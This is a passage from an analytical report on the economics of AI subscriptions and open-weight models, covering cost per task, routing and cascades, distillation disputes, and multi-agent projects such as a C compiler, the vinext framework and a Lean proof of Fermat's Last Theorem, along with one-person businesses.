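| Google AI Ultra (20x), Gemini 4 Carbon | $3,477 | 17.4 | 23.0% |
| Claude Ultra, Fable 5.2 | $2,460 | 12.3 | 32.5% |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on models for everyday work has narrowed from about five times to 2.6 times. All three companies give a smaller discount on a more expensive model. Besides the cap, Fable 5.2 uses up the allowance 3.6 times as fast as Opus 5.5. This protects the seller without a visible cut, because a subscriber who moves to the best model pays the same fee but runs out sooner.

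Cheaper plans vary more in how much usage they give per dollar. Anthropic's plans, from $20 to $200 a month, all give Opus 5.5 usage worth 57 to 59 times the fee. The $20 ChatGPT Plus plan gives 9.3 times its fee, and Google AI Pro gives 26 times. Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranges from 2.4 times on its $19 plan to 6.5 times on its $199 plan.

Google's large allowance is recent and seems to be attracting customers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of AI Ultra subscribers has more than doubled since the launch of Gemini 4, according to Infobae's *Google asegura que los suscriptores de su plan más caro de IA* (2026). He didn't say how many there were to begin with.

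Starting in December, ChatGPT and Codex will share one allowance measured in tokens on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Instant chat, the quick mode for ordinary questions, won't count towards it. OpenAI expects that most people won't have to wait for a reset more often than before. Keverenge (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the shared allowance, so the December figures for ChatGPT may soon need another revision.

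### What the allowance means in tasks

Dividing an allowance by the cost per task shows roughly how many tasks it covers. The table uses the costs on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index from October and November, including the estimate of about 94 cents for GPT-6.2 Sol. The last column shows how many tasks the $200 fee would buy at list price.

| $200 plan, model and effort | Index score | Tasks a month, full use | Tasks a month, 10% use | Tasks for $200 at list price |
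|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Ultra, Fable 5.2, maximum | 65 | 93 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Ultra, Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | 1,200 | 120 | 20 |
| ChatGPT Pro 200, GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 4,800 | 480 | 210 |
| Claude Ultra, Opus 5.5, low | 35 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 200 |

OpenAI's plan is the better deal at this level of performance because it covers about four times as many tasks as Claude Ultra. Claude Ultra includes tokens worth 2.6 times as much, but Opus 5.5 at maximum effort costs more than ten times as much per task as Sol and scores only one point higher. The $20 plans differ less. ChatGPT Plus covers about 200 tasks a month, and Claude Pro covers about 110.

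Google's plan may also cover more programming work than Claude Ultra. HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* reports that Gemini 4 Neon matched Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's coding test at about half the cost per task. At that cost, the slightly smaller allowance on Google's plan would cover about 1.8 times as many coding tasks as Claude Ultra's.

These counts are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The index's tasks use a different mix of tokens from the long agent runs that SemiAnalysis priced, and the mix affects the size of the allowance because a plan's credit rates don't follow list prices. The counts also include attempts that fail.

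These estimates are precise enough to show when a subscription is worth buying. Someone who would otherwise pay list price for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort recovers the $200 monthly fee after about 20 tasks, or 1.7% of the allowance. If list price includes a 75% margin, Anthropic still makes money on that person until they reach about 80 tasks, or 6.8%, so both benefit between 20 and 80 tasks a month. Beyond that, the fees of people who use less have to cover the subscriber's extra use.

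## Cheap and downloadable models

People who don't want to depend on a subscription's changing limits can use an open-weight model instead. Once they download it, nobody can withdraw it. If they don't want to run it themselves, they can usually rent it from one of several competing cloud companies. But open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, whose parameters stay with the companies that made them.

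Open-weight models vary widely in cost. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that tasks on Artificial Analysis's tests cost an average of $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Claude Fable. Some closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, are also cheap.

### How far behind they are

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how good a model a person could run at home on one gaming graphics card. It used Nvidia's RTX 4090 for the earlier part of the period and the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, for the later part. For each benchmark, it fitted one trend line to the best models small enough for the card and another to the best models overall, then measured the average lag between the two.

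The small models were 6.3 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a general knowledge test) and 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the index in July 2025, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored nearly eight months earlier. On LM Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, the lag was 12.4 months. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in ordinary use than on the benchmarks.

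The card's memory limits the size of the model because it has to hold the parameters, the context and about 2 GiB of other data. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, and Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GiB for a context of 8,000 tokens. That left about 21 GiB, enough for roughly 40 billion parameters at 4-bit precision. A context of 20,000 tokens would take about 15 GiB and lower the limit to around 25 billion parameters. On the same assumptions, the 108,000 tokens that the example agent sends at its fiftieth step would need over 80 GiB. Many newer models store their context much more compactly, but a home computer is still better suited to short questions than to long agent runs.

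Epoch AI hasn't listed a newer estimate for consumer cards, but its 2026 data allow a rough check. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, which would fit on an RTX 5090 by the same rule, came out in February 2026. Its hosted version scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 and scored 147.3, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. This check uses only one small model, whose score has an uncertainty interval from 141 to 151, and a better small model may have been closer.

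The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model wasn't significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to outscore that earlier leading model. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

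Other measurements mostly fall between two and seven months:

| What the study compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that models can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General ability on the day an open model comes out | 2024 to 2026 | 2 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |

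The first figure comes from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The last two figures are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The second comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. According to HeadTopics, he found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the lag users experience on an average day.

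These lags are for models that few people can run at home. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23 points behind. Even that GPU may be a data-centre chip with several times the memory of a gaming card.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon (2026) published test scores when it released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and agent work, on 1 December. Unlike a lag in months, these scores show how many more tasks a cheap model will fail. The table gives them out of 100. The first two tests use private tasks that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training.

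| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (private, programming) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private, very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE (public, programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (public, professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public, research work) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |

Ergo fails about 35% of tasks on AI SWE, while Opus 5.5 fails about 15%. On very long tasks, Ergo fails 80% and Opus fails 40%. Yet both open models beat Opus on DeepSWE, so a buyer who looked only at that test would think the cheap models were better.

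Epoch AI has noticed the same pattern across open-weight models, which tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The difference between Kimi's results on DeepSWE and AI SWE fits that explanation. But Amazon chose the private tasks, which may resemble the work it designed Ergo to do.

Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task on AI SWE. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that this was a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which implies about $14 per task for Opus. Ergo's list prices are $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, a quarter and about a seventh of Opus's. Those differences are too small to explain a tenfold gap in cost, so Ergo probably used fewer tokens as well.

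Opus 5.5 is far cheaper at low effort than at maximum, so anyone considering Ergo to save money should try Opus at a lower setting too.

### When the cheap model wins

Ergo's cost per success on AI SWE is $1.41/0.654 = $2.16, compared with $14.10/0.853 = $16.53 for Opus. It is much the better buy if failures are obvious, as when a program either passes its tests or doesn't. The user can then retry a failed task or pass it to Opus:

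| Strategy | Average cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo once | $1.41 | 65% |
| Ergo, with one retry after a failure | $1.90 | 65–88% |
| Ergo, then Opus after a failure | $6.29 | 85–95% |
| Opus once | $14.10 | 85% |

The high end of each range assumes that failures are independent. The low end assumes that retries never help and that Opus can solve everything Ergo can. Even at the low end, trying Ergo first solves as many tasks as Opus alone at less than half the cost.

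Trying the cheap model first saves money if its success rate is higher than its cost as a share of the expensive model's. If Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus, it needs to succeed more than 10% of the time. Its 20.5% success rate on very long tasks would be enough if the cost ratio were the same for those tasks, but the user would wait through a failed attempt about four times out of five.

The calculation changes when failures go unnoticed. If the user accepts whatever the model produces and each failure later costs *F* dollars, Ergo costs $1.41 + 0.346*F* per task and Opus costs $14.10 + 0.147*F*. The two are equal when *F* is about $64, roughly half an hour of a programmer's time at $120 an hour. A bug that takes an afternoon to find costs far more, so Opus is the better choice for work that nobody will check.

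The cost of checking a model's work can also cancel out the savings. The Rundown AI advises teams to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. If a person has to review every attempt and send failures back to the same model, Ergo stops being cheaper once each review costs about $40.

### Sending each task to the right model

A person with many kinds of work can use both models. The sequence above, often called a cascade, gives the expensive model only the tasks that the cheap one has visibly failed. With routing, software or the user instead guesses how hard a task is and picks a model before work begins.

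Routing avoids paying for cheap attempts that would fail. If a router sends 70 of 100 programming tasks to Ergo and 30 to Opus, the bill at the costs above is about $522, compared with $629 for the cascade and $1,410 for Opus alone. But a router can misclassify a hard task as easy, and unless something checks the result, the user gets a bad answer without knowing it. The two methods work well together. The router picks the first model, and a test determines whether to try a better one.

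HeadTopics' *Artificial AnalysisがAIモデル選定と一元管理システムTokedexを公開* describes Tokedex, an open-source tool that can, for example, send requests to the cheapest model scoring at least 50 on the Intelligence Index. Users then don't have to follow price changes, but an average score is a weak guide to performance on a particular task. Ergo and Opus score the same on AutomationBench-AA but are 40 points apart on Terminal-Bench Science. Testing models on a few dozen of the user's own past tasks would be a better guide.

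It is usually best to switch models between tasks rather than partway through one, which would lose the caching discount.

In July, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies worried about their AI bills were shifting towards cheaper open-source models.

### Running a model oneself

The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which at 4-bit precision take up nearly 19 times the memory of an RTX 5090 graphics card. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that the smallest version of Ergo needs at least four Nvidia GB300 data-centre chips. Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that the model needs at least eight GB300s. A speaker at the AI Engineer World's Fair said the smaller GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could run on a high-end workstation or a server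 with eight professional graphics cards.

An individual can afford to run a small model on one gaming card, but this isn't necessarily cheaper than renting. Suppose an RTX 5090 costs $2,500, its price in August 2025, and lasts three years in a computer the buyer already owns. If the machine draws 600 watts and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs about 10 cents an hour. The card's purchase price adds another 9.5 cents an hour if the machine runs constantly for all three years.

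The cost per token depends on speed. To produce each token, the card has to read all the parameters the model uses. A 32-billion-parameter model that uses every parameter takes up about 17 gigabytes, and the card can read roughly 1.8 terabytes a second, so it can't produce more than about 100 tokens a second for one user. The table assumes 60. When the card handles many requests at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, so the table assumes a total of 1,000 tokens a second for large batches of short requests.

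| Use of the card | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| One request at a time, running 10% of the time | $4.87 |
| One request at a time, running constantly | $0.91 |
| Many requests at once, running 10% of the time | $0.29 |
| Many requests at once, running constantly | $0.05 |
| Renting DeepSeek V4 Flash (July 2026) | $0.18–0.28 |

Someone who runs one request at a time would pay about 47 cents per million tokens for electricity alone, more than the full price of renting. With large batches, owning the card costs less than the cheapest rental only if it runs for more than about four hours a day, producing 15 million tokens. Few individuals have that much suitable work, but cloud companies do because they can combine requests from many customers.

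The speeds are assumptions, and the calculation ignores input tokens. Agents use many of these, and an owner can reuse stored context without paying a cache fee, so counting them would favor owning. But a renter can switch to a better model next month, even one too large for the memory on the owner's card.

Large firms can do much better by hosting open models themselves. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running models by 73% this way. Stripe handles 50 million model calls a day, so its hardware is rarely idle. Firms that host models also take on work that a provider would otherwise do, including infrastructure, security, software updates and legal compliance, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

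For many individuals, the better reasons to run a model at home are privacy and control. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested three gaming cards for small businesses that didn't want to send their data to an outside company. Control mattered in June 2026, when a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, @IT reports, so it had to cut off everyone. A downloaded model would have kept working, though no provider would have been watching for misuse.

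### Distillation and the size of the gap

Distillation, one of the causes of falling prices, may also help open models stay close to the frontier. A developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) many questions or tasks, discards the bad answers and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the rest. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone.

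Epoch AI's data on small models show how much distillation can help. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model of the same size and family, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model, that scored 62%. Two months later, Alibaba's QwQ-32B made a similar gain, scoring 59% after training that relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

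Distilling one's own model is uncontroversial, but some Chinese companies are accused of distilling American models without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* explains that model companies present such distillation as a breach of their terms rather than of copyright, because the law on model outputs and weights is unsettled.

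The US government treats the practice as a threat. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations and suggested it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

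Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Much of the American industry also opposed a ban. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of the week. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that the signatories asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful extraction of a model.

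The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle this. An open model had already come close to the frontier before the current dispute. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. But Meta is an American company with plenty of chips, so its result doesn't show how close Chinese developers could have come without distillation.

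## What single people have done with agents

A person with a subscription can run many agents at once, and plenty of people have published accounts of what theirs produced. The accounts are hard to compare, because a project with one supervisor may also have relied on a colleague's software, an employer's money or someone else's tests. Four questions help to sort them:

- Who chose the goal? Someone has to pick a task that agents can finish and that is worth finishing.
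- Who supplied the expertise? It may come from the supervisor, the model, or earlier work such as published proofs and existing software.
- Who paid? Staff at AI companies can use amounts of AI that few other people could afford.
- Who checked the result? Automatic tests, customers and outside experts catch different faults.

Strictly speaking, a project is one person's work only if that person chose the goal, supplied the human expertise, paid for the agents and checked the result. Three of the best-known projects of 2026 don't meet that standard.

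### A C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had 16 agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. The target was demanding, since the compiler had to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, or about $10 a session.

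No agent was in charge. Each ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, an agent saved a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that tracked changes to the code forced the second to pick another.

This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working on the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got around this by writing a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was probably in that selection, and the program could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC. The agents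 could then work on different bugs at the same time.

Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback for the agents. When the agents started breaking old features as they added new ones, he set up automatic checks to block such changes. He also specified parts of the compiler's design. Someone who knew little about compilers would have struggled to do either.

The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites and can build Linux for three types of processor. But it can't build every program, and the code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It also relies on GCC for the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version came to over 60 KB and the limit is 32 KB. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

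Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also argued that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates implementation.

At $120 an hour, $20,000 pays for about four weeks of one programmer's time, and Carlini thought writing the compiler himself would have cost far more. The $20,000 excludes his own labour, which would add $9,600 at the same rate if he worked on it full time for the two weeks.

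### A web framework

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wanted to make it easier to run websites built with Next.js on its servers. Next.js is a popular framework (ready-made code for building websites) developed by Vercel, a Cloudflare competitor. Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, told LeadDev that an engineering director decided one weekend to see how far agents alone could get in building a replacement for Next.js.

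*How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Steve Faulkner, a self-described engineering manager, used AI agents to build a framework called vinext. He started on 13 February 2026, and in under a week vinext covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface. The work took over 800 agent sessions and about $1,100 in tokens, or roughly $1.40 a session.

Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. The agent wrote the code and its tests. He accepted the change if the tests passed; otherwise, the agent received the error messages and tried again. Other agents reviewed the code. Some changes were wrong, and Faulkner regularly had to redirect the agents.

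Much of the expertise came from other people. Claude had learned from years of Next.js documentation and tutorials, and Cloudflare copied some of Next.js's thousands of tests into vinext. Vinext also relied on Vite, an existing build tool, for much of the difficult work. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing. In early measurements, vinext built a single test application up to 4.4 times as fast as Next.js.

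Cloudflare called vinext experimental, but one customer was already using it on a test version of a US government site, CIO.gov. Within days, outsiders found serious security flaws. Vercel's chief executive (rauchg on X) announced that his company had found seven, two of them critical. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the security firm Hacktron found 24. The two lists may overlap. In one Hacktron finding, vinext stored a page containing one user's private data and served it to everyone. In another, an attacker could bypass access checks by encoding a web address twice, because different parts of the software decoded it at different stages.

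The tests missed these flaws because they mostly checked whether vinext behaved like Next.js in ordinary use. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) points out that vulnerabilities tend to be in cases nobody wrote a test for. Next.js may handle such a case safely because Vercel fixed it after an attack, but a copy built from the tests doesn't inherit the fix.

*How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes another search, by the code-review company cubic. Cubic ran thousands of agents against vinext for 24 hours and found a critical flaw that made it possible to bypass the login checks. All three companies had commercial reasons to publicise the flaws, but their work was also part of making vinext safe. The $1,100 covers neither that work nor Faulkner's time, which would cost $4,800 for a 40-hour week at $120 an hour.

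### Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

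Anthropic credits the idea to one of its researchers, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally told the agents which parts to do first. But according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a small team started the run, and the agents adapted 106 files from earlier projects, mainly one at Imperial College London. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, names Peng and three others as the builders of Prove2Me, the platform the agents used.

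Prove2Me keeps a graph of statements that shows which ones depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next and reuse what others have proved. In the first attempts, which didn't use it, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. Before starting on a statement, the agents usually had others check that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

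Lean checked every step of the proof, and two independent programs checked it again, one of which confirmed that the agents had proved the right theorem. Nobody had to read the 13 million lines to know that the proof was correct. This is a much stronger check than vinext's tests, because a gap anywhere in the logic would make the proof fail. But the proof still isn't easy to use, and Mathlib, Lean's community library, wouldn't accept the code in its current form.

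The project also started from a proof that people already understood. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial project and has a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He was more impressed by what it showed about translating existing proofs into Lean.

The agents produced about six billion output tokens, which would cost about $240,000 at Anthropic's price of $40 per million for Fable 5.2. Input tokens would cost extra.

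The Russian report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents, using an early version of Fable 5.2, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me. They used about $80,000 worth of output tokens, a third as many as the earlier run, and their proof was a seventh as long. They also had a head start, because Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate results to aim for and 47 smaller results already proved in earlier work.

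This time Anthropic made one agent the leader of the other 999 and let it decide how to run the project. In the first ten minutes, it set up a shared database for tasks, plans, notes and finished work. It then assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement. After about half an hour, it set aside 47 statements that the agents considered too hard for the time allowed and moved almost all of them to ten others, which they proved in about 70 minutes. Later it put about 750 agents on the hardest part, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of success. They split it into 2,418 subtasks and finished it 18 minutes before the end of the run. Carlini had handled a similar coordination problem himself when his 16 agents got in one another's way.

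Anthropic has tried the same approach with software. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reports that one engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop and has its own kernel, drivers and windows. If those agents wrote as quickly as the ones in the second Fermat run, their output alone would cost about $535,000 at list price.

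### What a subscriber could afford

The table converts these costs into months of full use of a $200 subscription. It uses the December figures for Anthropic's Claude Ultra plan, which includes either $11,726 of Opus 5.5 or $2,460 of Fable 5.2 a month at list price. The Fermat rows use the Fable figure, and the other rows use the Opus figure.

| Work | Cost at list price | Months of a fully used $200 plan |
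|---|---|---|
| Web framework | $1,100 | 0.1 |
| C compiler | $20,000 | 1.7 |
| One month's use by the median OpenAI researcher, October | $50,400 | 4.3 |
| Fermat, second run (output only) | $80,000 | 33 |
| Fermat, first run (output only) | $240,000 | 98 |

A subscriber's monthly allowance could cover the tokens for vinext, with most of it left over. To finish the C compiler in two weeks, as Carlini did, a subscriber would need about four plans, or $800 in fees. These estimates are rough because the projects used older models and a different mix of tokens from the one the plan figures are based on. A subscriber might also face restrictions on automated use. Carlini's loop started each session from a script, and Anthropic said it would charge separately for that kind of use.

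Both Fermat runs are well out of an ordinary subscriber's reach, but a smaller proof may be within it. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude Max plans to translate a proof of Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days, for at most $600 in fees. The experiment shows that the tokens are affordable, but not that an amateur could do the same, because the researchers worked at Anthropic and used Prove2Me.

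OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports median use of $2,400 a day in October among the company's staff, whose use is paid for by their employer. That comes to about $50,400 in a month of 21 working days, or 3.6 times the $14,000 of use that a $200 ChatGPT plan yielded in June when fully used. At the 90th percentile, a month's use would come to about $483,000.

The gap is new. In mid-August, OpenAI put the median researcher's use at a little over $600 a day, or about $12,600 a month, an amount that one $200 plan would have covered in June. Researchers have since quadrupled their use, while the plan now covers only $4,484 of use a month on GPT-6.2 Sol, so matching October's median takes 11 plans.

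Heavy use doesn't prove that the work was worth the money, since the researchers don't pay for it themselves, but they do seem to value their coding agents. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff.

### Projects and businesses on ordinary budgets

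A project described in wrenchatwork's blog post *The Sol/Fable Leap* comes close to the strict definition of one person's work. In July 2026, wrenchatwork used two consumer subscriptions to rebuild two side projects, a private customer-support agent and a sports-analysis system. Only wrenchatwork has judged the results. The work took over 2,000 prompts and about 100 hours of close involvement on nights and weekends, with some sessions between 2 and 4 a.m. because the usage allowance reset then. At $120 an hour, that time would be worth $12,000, while the subscriptions probably cost no more than $400 for the month.

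Paying customers are an outside check on one-person businesses, though they show only that there is demand. Under30CEO's *Solo Business Applications Climb as AI Fills the First Hire* includes an example from CNBC's reporting in November 2026. Kristin Ginn, a former Microsoft employee, started an AI consultancy in March and has booked or collected about $250,000. She pays less than $60 a month for AI. Her clients are presumably paying mainly for her knowledge, which fits Anthropic's finding that Claude Code does more good work when the worker understands the subject better.

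Alex Willen, the other example, runs about 12 online retail brands with no staff and expects sales of $2.5 million to $3 million this year. He still has to pay for goods, advertising and Amazon's fees out of that revenue. AI has clearly saved him money on product photography, which used to cost $2,000 to $5,000 a shoot. If each brand needed one shoot a year, he would save $24,000 to $60,000, or about 1–2% of sales. AI also helped him rebuild the online shop of a hunting-gear brand, and the shop's share of sales went from about 1% to roughly 30% in a recent month. About 80% of his revenue still comes through Amazon, which does much of the work that a larger company would need staff for.

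Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026) reports that Ben Broca, who founded a company in California in December 2025 to sell AI tools to entrepreneurs, has 10,000 paying customers and no employees. His agents write code, answer email and issue refunds. He forecasts $10 million in revenue this year, or $1,000 per customer, but a business that resells AI may spend much of that revenue on tokens.

The most famous case is Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs founded by Matthew Gallagher. After a New York Times profile in April 2026, many people saw it as the first one-person company worth a billion dollars. EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (2026) reports 2025 sales of $401 million and a projection of $1.8 billion for 2026. But Medvi handles only the marketing and the website. Other companies provide the doctors, drugs and deliveries, and presumably receive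 a good part of the revenue.

Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* quotes the profile's statement that Medvi is "technically not" a one-person company, since Gallagher employs his brother and some contractors. Medvi also has no official valuation. The US Food and Drug Administration had sent it a warning before the profile appeared (Buntz 2026, *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*), and the company faces a class action over spam. Dupré's *Sleaze at Scale* reports that Medvi advertised with fake doctors and fake before-and-after pictures. If so, some of the sales credited to automation came from deceiving customers.

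Founders who fail are less likely to be heard about. Huxiu's Chinese report *跟风“一人公司”：忙了半年，0收入* (June 2026) draws on interviews with five people who had tried to run one-person companies with AI. A 31-year-old software architect in Chengdu left a large technology company in January and worked nine or ten hours a day, six days a week. He paid only 150 yuan (about $20) a month for AI and launched two products, but had no users or income. A product manager in Hangzhou quickly built four products that nobody used, and at one point had 986 yuan left in his account.

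The agents had done much of the building in these cases, but the founders lacked customers. One of the five, a corporate trainer, had come across 50 or 60 such businesses and estimated that about 20% earned their founders a living and under 10% paid as well as a job. He thought the few who succeeded would have succeeded without AI too. His sample is informal but less biased towards success than a list of famous founders.

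### Counting one-person firms

Broader statistics avoid the problem of picking out famous cases, but they make it harder to see what AI contributed. The economist Liya Palagashvili, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, compared US business applications in industries where AI can do much of the work with those in industries where it can't. Under30CEO gives her results for a two-year period:

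| Type of application | Change |
|---|---|
| AI-exposed industries, no sign of early hiring | up 26.8% |
| AI-exposed industries, likely to hire | down 6.4% |
| Wholesale and construction, no sign of early hiring | down 0.4% |

The first row shows applications rising from about 222,000 to 281,000 a quarter. A generally better economy can't easily explain this, because applications in wholesale and construction didn't rise. Palagashvili testified to the US Senate that solo self-employment has also risen disproportionately in AI-exposed industries since early 2024, so the change isn't only in the number of applications filed.

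The Hoover Institution (2026), which interviewed Palagashvili in June, takes this as evidence that AI has helped one-person businesses grow. Palagashvili calls the work preliminary and doesn't claim it proves this. Industries that use AI heavily differ from construction in other ways, such as how easily people can work from home, and demand for their services may have grown for unrelated reasons. Some of the new firms will hire people later, and others will never sell anything.

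Even if AI caused the rise, it could have done so either by making it easier to run a business alone or by putting people out of work and pushing them into working for themselves. The rise would be good news in the first case but bad news in the second. Data on the founders' previous jobs and their income afterwards would help to tell the two apart.

One-person businesses vary widely in income. According to Sina Finance, Stripe found that the number of solo businesses taking in over $1 million a year on its platform doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number taking in over $10 million nearly tripled. Some of that growth may come from more firms using Stripe, and growth rates don't measure how common such businesses are. The same article puts the output of all 29.8 million independent operators in the US at $1.7 trillion, an average of about $57,000 each.

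Коммерсантъ's *Бизнес берут в свои руки* cites a Wall Street Journal report that China has over 7 million one-person AI start-ups, 50% more than a year earlier. More than half earn less than $1,000 a month, according to Honghub, a Chinese business incubator. Yuri Ammosov, of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, told Коммерсантъ that such businesses grow well up to about 10 million roubles in annual revenue, after which it becomes cheaper to use people again.

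On the whole, existing small companies don't seem to be replacing staff with AI. The payroll company Gusto found that headcount rose about 7% more at small companies that adopted AI than at similar ones that didn't, and about 10% more at those with fewer than ten people. Companies that were already growing may have been more likely to adopt AI, so this doesn't show that AI caused the hiring. But it suggests that many owners who could automate more work still want employees.

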